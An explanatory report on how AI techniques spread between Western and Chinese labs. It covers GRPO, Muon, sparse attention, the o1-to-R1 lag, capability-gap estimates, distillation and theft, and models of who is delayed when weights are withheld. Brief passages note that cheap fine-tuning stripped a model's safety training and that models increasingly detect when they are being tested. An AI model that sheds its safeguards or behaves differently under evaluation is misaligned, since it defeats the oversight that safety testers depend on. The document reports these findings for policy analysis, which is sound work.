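In a January 2024 paper, DeepSeek made two changes to the mixture-of-experts design. First, it split the experts into smaller ones and used more of them at a time. A router that picks 2 experts from 16 has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four and the router picks 8 from 64, the computation is the same but there are over 4.4 billion combinations, which lets experts specialise more narrowly. Second, DeepSeek kept some experts active for every token, so that the rest did not all have to learn the same common knowledge. Microsoft researchers had tried an always-active expert in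 2022. DeepSeek reported that its 16-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 7B with roughly 40% of the computation.

Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which leaves the chips holding the others idle. Google earlier penalised this imbalance during training, but the penalty can interfere with learning. DeepSeek-V3 instead raised or lowered each expert's score slightly depending on how many tokens the expert was receiving. V4 keeps that method, with a slight penalty for extreme imbalance. In the first few layers, V4 assigns tokens to experts by a fixed rule that Facebook researchers published in 2021.

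Mistral adopted both this layout and the attention design for Mistral Large 3. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, also combined routed experts with a shared one. Meta has not published a technical report for it, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta drew on DeepSeek's work.

### Reinforcement learning without a second model

DeepSeek published Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. It later used the method to train R1, the reasoning model it released four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

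GRPO simplifies Proximal Policy Optimization, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. In the older method, a second network called a critic predicts how well an answer will score. Training then makes the answer more likely if it scores better than predicted and less likely if it scores worse. The critic is often as large as the model, so the developer has to store and train two large networks.

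GRPO replaces the critic with an average. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a checker gives each a reward *r*. The advantage of answer *i*, which determines how strongly training favours it, is

*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.*

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem, two of them correct. The correct answers get a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The developer no longer needs the critic but has to generate several answers per question. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

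The principle behind GRPO dates back to at least 1992, when the American computer scientist Ronald Williams described how to train a network by comparing rewards with a baseline. In February 2024, shortly after DeepSeek published GRPO, researchers at the Canadian company Cohere also proposed dropping the critic and comparing each answer's reward with the average of the others. DeepSeek's most valuable contribution may therefore have been its evidence that such a simple method could train a strong reasoning model.

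Western labs openly adopted GRPO. Mistral used a modified form for Magistral, its first reasoning model, in June 2025, and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle built on it for Olmo 3. DeepSeek still uses GRPO in V4 to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding. It then merges them by training a single model on the specialists' judgments of that model's answers. For this step, DeepSeek cites earlier work, including a 2025 publication by Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up.

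### Longer texts at lower cost

Latent attention shrinks what a model stores for each token, but the cache still grows with every token, and so does the work of searching it. The design in *DeepSeek-V4* also reduces the number of stored entries.

V4 alternates two kinds of attention layer. The first kind, compressed sparse attention, uses learned weights to merge the entries for every *m* tokens into one. An "indexer" that takes little compute then scores the merged entries for relevance to the current token, and the main attention calculation uses only the *k* highest-scoring entries. The second kind, heavily compressed attention, merges far more tokens into each entry and uses all of the merged entries. Both kinds also use a short stretch of recent tokens uncompressed, because recent words usually matter most.

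If the first kind of layer merges 4 tokens at a time and the second merges 128, a text of a million tokens becomes 250,000 entries in the first and about 7,800 in the second. The model skips most of the entries in the first kind, but the second has few enough that the model can process them all.

DeepSeek estimates that, on a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 did, even though V4-Pro uses more parameters per token. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's computation and 7% of its cache. V4's cache is also about 2% as large as it would be with a common form of Google's grouped-query attention. The savings are smaller on ordinary conversations, which are much shorter. Some of the savings also come from storing numbers at lower precision.

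Several parts of V4 have Western predecessors. In 2019, OpenAI researchers published a form of sparse attention, and DeepMind researchers published a transformer that compressed its older memories. V4's attention heads all share the same merged entries, and Shazeer proposed this kind of sharing in 2019. DeepSeek also credits OpenAI for a small mechanism that lets an attention head give little weight to every part of the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use this mechanism, so at least one Western lab seems to have shared a method as well as a model by releasing weights.

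Other Chinese labs have built on DeepSeek's attention work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had latent attention in 24 of its 93 layers, and Raschka reports that Moonshot replaced it in K3.1 Pro with a version of DeepSeek's sparse attention. The other 69 layers use Moonshot's own method, whose memory stays the same size however long the text becomes. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, traces that method through the earlier designs linear attention, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. Researchers in Switzerland published early versions of linear attention and DeltaNet, and researchers at MIT and Nvidia published Gated DeltaNet in December 2024.

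Moonshot says K3's design yields 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute. If so, Moonshot gave away a gain nearly as large as the threefold gain from the secret in the worked example. Western labs do not say how much of Moonshot's gain they had already discovered.

### Muon, a method that went both ways

An optimizer is the algorithm that updates a model's parameters after each batch of training text. Most developers have used AdamW, which two researchers in Germany published in 2017. It adjusts each parameter using only that parameter's recent history.

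Keller Jordan, an American researcher, and several collaborators published an alternative called Muon in 2024. They developed it in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and changes them together. It works in three steps:

1. It adds the latest gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the error, to a running total of earlier ones.
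2. It adjusts this total so that every independent direction of change has about the same strength.
3. It updates the parameters with the adjusted matrix.

The adjustment matters because a few directions usually dominate the total. By equalising them, Muon also learns from weaker directions that may be useful.

An exact calculation of the adjusted matrix would be slow, so Muon approximates it with repeated multiplication. If a direction has strength *s*, each round changes it to

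*3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.*

A direction with strength 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. Later rounds keep it in the neighbourhood of 1.

Jordan's team had shown that the Muon optimizer worked on small models. Moonshot researchers tested it on larger ones in February 2025. They added weight decay, which stops parameters from growing too large, and rescaled the updates so that developers could reuse settings they had tuned for AdamW. They reported that Muon then needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same performance, and released Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model trained with Muon.

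In July 2025 Moonshot used Muon to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Attention scores could grow out of control at that size, so the team added a step that limits them. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) described the result as critical evidence that Muon could work at trillion-parameter scale. DeepSeek then adopted Muon for most of V4, along with Moonshot's weight decay and rescaling. It uses Jordan's published coefficients for the first eight rounds and different ones for two more, which bring the strengths to almost exactly 1.

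Moonshot's changes also reached Western developers. PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use and that was first developed in the United States, added Muon in 2025 and offers Moonshot's rescaling as an option. Essential AI, a San Francisco company, published its own tests in May 2025 and also found that Muon outperformed AdamW.

Both sides of the debate over restriction can cite this history. An American result may have halved one of Moonshot's largest costs, which is what advocates of secrecy fear. But Moonshot then paid for a test at a scale few academics or small companies could afford, and published the results. A rule for frontier labs also would not have covered the original work, which came from a small group working in public.

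### What the citations show

Tracing individual techniques can mislead, because a writer can choose ones that happen to have Western origins, but a paper's references offer a rough check. Besides the work described above, *DeepSeek-V4* cites Google's 2017 transformer paper and research led by Meta on predicting several tokens at once. It also takes a method for connecting layers from ByteDance and much of its optimizer from Moonshot. If Western papers stopped appearing, Chinese labs would still have each other's to read.

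Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) report in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that China's AI output has risen sharply relative to America's, even when papers are weighted by citations. The weighted total measures how much attention Chinese papers receive, but is less informative about how much they borrow from Western work. To measure that dependence, a study would have to trace citations between Chinese and Western papers, and separate citations for a method from those that merely acknowledge earlier work.

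Jin and colleagues instead asked whether American restrictions on chips coincided with a turn towards open AI in China, and counted other signs of use. They combined Chinese policy documents, model releases, patents and scientific papers with records from GitHub, the website where programmers share code.

For their main test, the researchers counted weekly "forks", which are copies of a project that developers make to use or change it. They compared the counts before and after four American policy events between August 2022 and December 2024, including three changes to export controls. They also compared language-model projects with other software, and activity they associated with China against activity they associated with the United States. Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American group. The Chinese increase equals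 one extra fork a week for every seven projects.

The researchers see this as consistent with Chinese developers turning to open AI because access to foreign technology had become less certain. But they inferred location from the time of day, assigning every fork up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. If those hours are in universal time, which GitHub records, the Chinese group includes most of the European working day and the American morning. DeepSeek also released V3 within four weeks of the December 2024 controls, so the popularity of a new model could also explain the copying of code.

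Jin and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms related to saving compute, such as model compression and efficient inference. China's count rose relative to America's after the October 2022 chip controls, which fits the view that scarcity pushed Chinese researchers towards efficiency. But the measure is the difference between the two countries' counts, and China's total AI output was also growing faster, so the gap could have widened without any change in what Chinese researchers chose to study.

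Their evidence on exchange is more direct. They counted papers that named any of five open model families (Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek). American and Chinese researchers mentioned the Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, at broadly similar rates. Company researchers in both countries used models from both, with a modest preference for their own country's. Chinese developers also copied American open models extensively.

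American patents, by contrast, almost never mentioned Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and political concerns discourage companies from naming Chinese models. Delay may partly explain this too, since patent applications usually stay confidential for 18 months and DeepSeek became famous only in January 2025.

Researchers who mention Qwen in a paper have usually tested or adapted its weights, which is little evidence that they learned anything from Alibaba's methods. The study is therefore better evidence that Chinese and Western researchers use each other's models than that they use each other's techniques. It also concerns restrictions on chips, so it offers at most an analogy for restrictions on publication.

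Even a perfect citation count would not show whether a lab needed the papers it cites. Researchers cite work they depended on and work they found after solving the problem themselves. DeepSeek and Cohere reached similar training methods in the same month, and a later paper may cite both when either would have been enough.

References also leave out influences that a lab doesn't acknowledge, such as knowledge that staff bring from previous employers. A lab that distils a rival's model has little reason to say so. The Decoder notes that K3 scored near the best Western models on popular benchmarks but did much worse in mathematics and in independent tests of its hacking skills, which could be a sign of distillation. It could equally mean that Moonshot trained K3 less on those subjects, and K3's reference list would be the same in either case.

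## How long does an unpublished technique stay ahead?

Reference lists show what Chinese labs read, but not how they would have managed without it. The best evidence on that comes from cases where a Western lab kept an important method secret and Chinese labs had to work it out, and OpenAI's first reasoning models are the closest example.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 12 September 2024. It did not publish the training method. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper. The technique proved valuable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the best scores on its index of model ability have risen by 14 points a year since o1's release, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way.

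When OpenAI announced o1, it said that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning. It also published charts showing that o1's scores rose with more training compute and with more time on each question. OpenAI withheld the algorithm, the rewards and the data. It hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, but published a few full examples in which readers could see the model catch a mistake and start again. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked, roughly what kind of training it needed, and that more compute would improve the results, whereas German physicists in 1941 had no such hint that graphite would work in a reactor.

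DeepSeek disclosed far more. Its researchers described R1-Zero, a version they trained by reinforcement learning alone, using GRPO and simple rules for checking answers. Its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. They trained R1 itself first on several thousand worked examples and later on about 800,000 more, most of which DeepSeek's own models had written. They also reported that they had tried scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through possible continuations as a chess program does, and that both had failed. They did not release the training data or the full training code.

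At face value, OpenAI's secret lasted a little over four months, but rediscovery may have been even faster. DeepSeek publicly previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1. Moonshot described its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, within days of R1, so at least two Chinese labs had found workable methods. DeepSeek had also published GRPO seven months before o1's release, so it was already working on the problem.

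Other facts point to a longer lead. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before September. R1 also fell short of the finished o1, which came out in December 2024. Epoch AI scores o1-mini, one of the September models, at 136.6 and the finished o1 at 142.7. In a separate calculation, Epoch AI scores R1 at 139.3 and DeepSeek's May 2025 update at 141.8, within the margin of error of o1's score. By that comparison, DeepSeek matched the finished o1 five months after its release and more than eight months after OpenAI first showed o1's results.

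In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. If R1 learned from o1's answers, the four-month gap is much better evidence of how quickly a lab can copy a product on sale than of how quickly it can rediscover a method.

But DeepSeek could not simply have copied o1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid most of it, and R1-Zero's training used no worked examples. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning strengthens abilities that a base model already has to some degree, so even this indirect help may have mattered. Soon after DeepSeek published its recipe, university researchers used it to reproduce a small version of R1-Zero's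 improvement, which suggests that the method works without access to o1. But they started from Alibaba's Qwen models, which may also have been trained on web pages containing OpenAI's text.

### How far Chinese models trail

A single episode could be a fluke, so it helps to look at how far Chinese models have trailed American ones in general. The usual method borrows from school testing. If some pupils sit an easy exam and others a hard one, a statistician can still rank them all by estimating each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the simplest version, a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

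*p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).*

The probability is one half when a model's ability equals the difficulty, and rises towards one as ability grows. Once every model has an ability score, an analyst can look up when an American model first reached a Chinese model's current score.

Using an index of this type, Epoch AI finds that American labs have made every frontier model since 2023. In data up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, instead compare open models with closed ones, regardless of country. They find that open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, up slightly from the three months Epoch found the previous October.

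The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results and weighted the five subjects equally. It found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked level with models only two months old.

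Most of that difference comes from unfamiliar tasks. V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers can tune a model for public tests, and the answers can leak into its training data, so private tests are better evidence of general ability.

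CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported similar results from the institute's own cybersecurity tests. In those tests, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks.

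Moonshot then announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a web design test. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI". Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, thought K3 had cut the gap from six to nine months, a figure that was debated, to perhaps three to five.

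The most careful estimate of how far K3 trails the US frontier is in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). K3 was only about a month and a half behind on an index of everyday usefulness that heavily weights short coding tasks, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when scaling01 applied Epoch's method to the early results. K3 did poorly in some areas, such as advanced mathematics, where it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

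| Chinese model (2026) | Assessed by | Subject | Comparable American model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | CAISI | General | GPT-5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI | General | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | UK AISI | Long cyberattacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 |
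| Kimi K3 (July) | scaling01 | General | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |

The two governments also tested K3's hacking skills together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 beat GLM-5.2 but completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 real browser flaws, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. The agencies did not estimate the American lead in months.

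News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% difference in performance from Stanford's AI Index in April. In July, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a 6% gap from Bloomberg Intelligence, down from 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3% in October and also called it the lowest on record. These figures plainly use different measures, and none can be read as a delay. The gap also depends on the test, since V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on the science questions and by 34 on PortBench.

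The figures in months measure how long ago an American model first did what a Chinese model can do now. But a lab deciding whether to keep a new technique secret needs to know how long rivals will take to reach what it has today, which can differ when the frontier jumps. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026, and it scored far above earlier models. On Scaling01's trend lines, Moonshot or Z.ai would match it around the end of December 2026, nearly nine months later, although K3 was then only about five months behind by the first measure. On the broader Chinese trend, the date was in March 2027. Counting the lead from release also leaves out the previous six weeks, since Anthropic's own staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February.

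### Did the lag grow as Western labs published less?

There is little sign that Chinese models fell further behind after Western labs stopped describing their best methods. If secrecy worked well, the gap should have grown. UK AISI found that open models trailed by six to ten months in cybersecurity for most of 2025, and by four to seven in mid-2026. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's April model was eight months behind overall and Z.ai's June model six. Epoch's comparison of open and closed models showed the gap growing, but only by a month. During the years these figures cover, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published little about how they built their best models.

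Western secrecy may still have had an effect, since without it China's labs might have caught up sooner. The United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, and ChatGPT, which led companies to publish less, came out the next month. Both should have lengthened the lag, and they began too close together for us to separate their effects by comparing dates. Since the lag didn't lengthen, something else must have offset them. China's labs hired more researchers, spent more and began publishing techniques for one another to use. Some obtained smuggled chips or distilled American models.

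Large labs still shared most of their methods before 2023, so a proper comparison needs several years of lag measurements from that period, but few Chinese language models were then strong enough to compare. The comparison also needs a yearly measure of how many useful techniques Western labs withheld. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers too many other subjects to serve as that measure.

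The measured gap can also shrink when American labs delay their releases. Scaling01 suspects this happened in the summer of 2026, when they were unsure what the government would let them sell. If so, K3 looked closer to the frontier than it was.

New chip restrictions will make later figures just as hard to interpret. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. If the lag grows that long, advocates of secrecy may count it as a success, but a chip shortage could cause the entire change even if American labs published everything.

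In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. That question is closer to what policymakers need. They divide China's abilities into those it develops with its own chips, researchers and data, and those it gets from the United States. The American sources they list are smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage and returning staff, and the use of American models in research. The list does not include reading American papers, and a ban on publishing would do little about anything on it.

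### Distillation, theft and staff moves

Helen Toner outlined several of these routes for the Senate in April 2026. She leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

Labs routinely distil their own models, as Google does when it makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger ones. American companies object when a competitor distils their models against their terms of service. Toner cites Anthropic's finding that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that Anthropic judged to be attempts at distillation. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity.

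Sixteen million answers were enough to matter in the later stages of training, where developers can do a lot with far fewer. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for R1, a twentieth as many. The answers would be only a tiny part of the text used in a frontier model's initial training. The count does not show how much the three companies gained, because they may have discarded many of the answers or used them only to test their own models.

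Toner thinks distillation gives Chinese labs at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the only reason they keep up, or even the main one. It provides training data that lets a lab shorten or skip some stages of development, but the lab still needs its own base model, engineers and chips. Anthropic puts more weight on distillation. In July, the company said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

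Scaling01 looked for its effect in past test results and found that the leading Chinese labs' scores had risen faster than American labs' scores since about August to October 2025. Distillation could explain this, as could the relative ease of following a path others have found, or Chinese labs' attention to popular tests. Scaling01 had also selected the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, which would exaggerate any trend.

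A ban on methods papers would not stop distillation, because a distiller needs access to a model, not an explanation of how it works. Companies have to watch for it among their customers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information on suspected cases through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Toner had heard in private conversations that company lawyers advised limiting this cooperation for fear of antitrust law, and she asked the Justice Department to clarify what the law allows. Stricter monitoring will also block some legitimate customers.

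Toner's examples of theft vary in how much they reveal about training methods. The hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 took algorithmic secrets, though Toner does not say that they reached a Chinese lab. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had copied large amounts of confidential material while working at Google in 2022 and 2023, in the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. But much of what Ding took concerned Google's AI chips, and Toner notes that stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to an advanced factory, and that nearly all such factories belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

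In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. Much of it could probably help someone train a model. Stolen data is in some ways more useful than a stolen method, because a lab can train on good data without understanding how anyone else used it.

Staff moves leave much less evidence and don't show up in court cases or counts of suspicious accounts. Toner says researchers frequently carry algorithmic secrets in their heads to new employers and other countries. This may be the hardest route to close, because former employees remember which experiments worked even if the company forbids them to take documents. Toner wants closer vetting of people with access to the most sensitive secrets but opposes broad measures against immigrants, because American AI depends heavily on foreign researchers.

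She also warned senators not to attribute all of China's progress to theft. She thinks legitimate factors, including Chinese scientists' own innovations, and other illegitimate ones together matter at least as much as distillation. This weakens the case for holding China back through secrecy, because better security doesn't stop a capable lab from finding the same method through its own experiments.

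### A worked example with five routes

The value of closing one route depends on how fast the others are. The example below uses invented rates because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an American lab discovers a technique that can reach a Chinese lab by five independent routes, and each route's chance of delivering it stays the same from week to week.

| Route | Rate per year (invented) | Average wait if this were the only route |
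|---|---|---|
| Western papers | 4 | 3 months |
| Other Chinese labs' papers | 1.5 | 8 months |
| Rediscovery | 1 | 12 months |
| Distillation | 1 | 12 months |
| Leaks | 0.5 | 24 months |

If a route has rate *λ*, the chance that it has delivered nothing after *t* years is *e^(−λt)*. The Chinese lab is still waiting only if none of the five routes has delivered, so we multiply the five chances. The rates add up to 8, which makes the combined chance *e^(−8t)* and the average wait one eighth of a year, or 1.5 months.

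If Western labs stop publishing, the rates add up to 4 and the average wait becomes 3 months. Western papers were by far the fastest route, but closing it adds only a month and a half to the wait. If Chinese labs stop publishing too, the total falls to 2.5 and the wait rises to 4.8 months. The chance that the technique stays secret for a year is about 8% in that case, compared with 2% when only Western papers stop.

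Closing one route adds more time when others are already closed. Preventing every leak would lengthen the wait by only 0.1 months if all five routes were open, but by 1.2 months if both kinds of paper had already ended. Ending both kinds of paper would add 3.3 months on its own. Doing so and stopping leaks would add 4.5 months, more than the sum of their separate effects.

A rate of 4 a year for Western papers is probably too high for the most valuable techniques, because leading labs already hide them. If that rate were 1, the average wait would be 2.4 months without a new rule and 3 months with one, so the rule would lengthen it by about 18 days.

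In practice, the routes also affect one another, which can lengthen or shorten the wait. Chinese papers often build on Western ones, and so do the experiments that lead to rediscovery. If the rates for both fall by half when Western papers disappear, the rates for all the routes add up to 2.75, and the wait is 4.4 months instead of 3. But a lab that can no longer read about a technique may put more people to work on finding it. If that doubles the rate of rediscovery and changes nothing else, the wait is 2.4 months.

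Techniques also differ in how hard they are to find. Suppose that, without Western papers, half of them each reach a Chinese lab at a rate of 7 a year and the other half at a rate of 1. The average rate is still 4, but the average wait is almost seven months, because the easy techniques take 1.7 months on average and the hard ones take a year. Publishing in the West adds 4 to each rate. Withholding an easy technique therefore delays it by less than three weeks on average, while withholding a hard one delays it by nearly ten months. Almost all the benefit of secrecy would come from the hard techniques, and a lab may not know which those are when it decides whether to publish.

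Distillation and rediscovery are also linked, because both become easier once a company starts selling a product. When OpenAI released o1, it gave rivals a model to query and proof that the approach worked. Suppose, in the example, that a lab withholds both the paper and the model, which stops distillation and halves the rate of rediscovery. The average wait rises from 3 months to 4.8, the same as if Chinese labs had stopped publishing. But the lab would have to give up sales of the model for as long as it wanted to keep the advantage.

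## Whom does withholding model weights delay?

Besides rival labs, withholding weights affects criminals, hospitals and small companies. Few of these could train a frontier model, so how long they wait depends mostly on when another lab releases the weights of one as good.

### What makes weights different

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways open models differ from closed ones. More people can obtain them, and users can adapt them more freely. Users can also run them on their own machines, so a hospital doesn't have to send patient records to the developer. The developer can't revoke downloaded copies and usually can't see how people use them.

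A lab can't take back published weights or a published paper, but the weights, unlike the paper, are a working system that somebody can misuse straight away. A company that keeps its weights private can ban an abusive customer, improve its filters after an attack, or withdraw the model altogether.

Users who have the weights can also remove a model's refusals cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which ten well-chosen examples, costing less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training. The researchers did this to an open model and also to a closed OpenAI model, which customers could train further on their own examples. Closed weights therefore don't guarantee that safeguards will hold, though OpenAI could close the account of a customer who removed them.

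### Marginal risk

Keeping a model closed achieves little if people can download another that does the same things. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose judging an open release by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already allow.

To estimate marginal risk, an analyst names a specific threat and who is behind it, then describes how much of that harm already occurs and what defences exist. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models increase the harm, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of these steps. Those six studies might still be right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models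 increased it.

Using this method, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Attackers had used automated tools to find flaws for years, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had automated the search with an open model. But users can tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and people had already used such models to harm real victims. Withholding new image models would not help much, because the existing ones run on a phone.

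The low estimate for software flaws dates from February 2024 and needs redoing. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated attack on a small corporate network, though in only one of ten attempts and against a network with no active defenders.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, also uses marginal risk but warns against relying on a single comparison at launch, because users may later fine-tune a model in ways that weaken its safeguards and because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. It recommends deciding in advance which events should prompt a new assessment.

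Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits. A single estimate for all of society can also hide large differences between people. For example, a spy agency may have had an equivalent model for months while the hospital it attacks had none.

### Commey's model of who waits

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model with three groups of actors outside the lab. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a model, buy access through middlemen or use a model released abroad. Opportunists have little skill or money and misuse whatever is easy to get. Defenders include the many people who maintain software and protect organisations, often on small budgets.

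The lab has already trained a model that could help with both attack and defence, and it can choose among four policies:

- Under controlled access, it keeps the weights and lets approved users query the model on its servers.
- With a defender-first window, it gives selected defenders early access and releases the weights to everyone later.
- With safeguarded open weights, it releases the weights immediately, with refusals that skilled users can remove.
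- With minimally restricted open weights, it releases them immediately with few safeguards.

While the lab withholds the weights, adversaries and defenders look for substitutes. As in the five-route example, Commey adds the rates for theft, distillation, foreign releases and other routes to get one rate for each group. The baseline rate is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, which means an average wait of about 12.6 months, and 0.70 a year for defenders, which means about 17 months. Commey chose these rates as illustrations and did not estimate them from data.

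Restriction delays both groups, and the model compares how much access each one loses. Suppose an actor finds a substitute after *T* years and then keeps it. Commey counts early access for more than late access by multiplying access at time *t* by *e^(−ρt)*. With the paper's discount rate, *ρ* = 0.35, access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today. Adding up everything from *T* onwards gives *e^(−ρT) / ρ*. If the actor finds substitutes at rate *λ*, the average of this over all possible waits is

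*A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).*

*A* gets larger whenever *λ* does. Under restriction, adversaries therefore have more discounted access than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster.

With the paper's values, permanent access from today equals 1/0.35, or 2.86, discounted years. Withholding the weights reduces this on average to 2.09 for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, losses of 0.77 and 0.95, which leaves adversaries ahead by about two months. Defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

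A government may care more about a particular date, such as a year from now. The chance that an actor still has no substitute after *t* years is again *e^(−λt)*. If the model would give that actor ability *q*, releasing it adds an average of *q · e^(−λt)* to the actor's ability at that time. The table gives this average for three cases from the paper, one year after the decision.

| Case | Adversaries' rate | Defenders' rate | *q* for adversaries / defenders | Release adds to adversaries | Release adds to defenders |
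|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline values | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.10 / 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 / 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Model much more useful for attack | 2 | 0.5 | 5 / 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the baseline case, release helps defenders slightly more than adversaries, even though the model is a little more useful to adversaries. In the next case, most defenders would have found a substitute within the year but most adversaries would not, so adversaries gain 3.7 times as much from release as defenders do. This could happen if defenders had contracts with several AI companies and the adversary was a poor state under sanctions. In the last case, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain more from release, because the model is five times as useful to them as it is to defenders.

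Opportunists have almost no other way to get a comparable model, so their rate of finding substitutes is close to zero and they gain nearly the full benefit of a release. Withholding weights delays this group most. A government worried mainly about opportunists could therefore favour withholding even if states and organised criminals found substitutes quickly.

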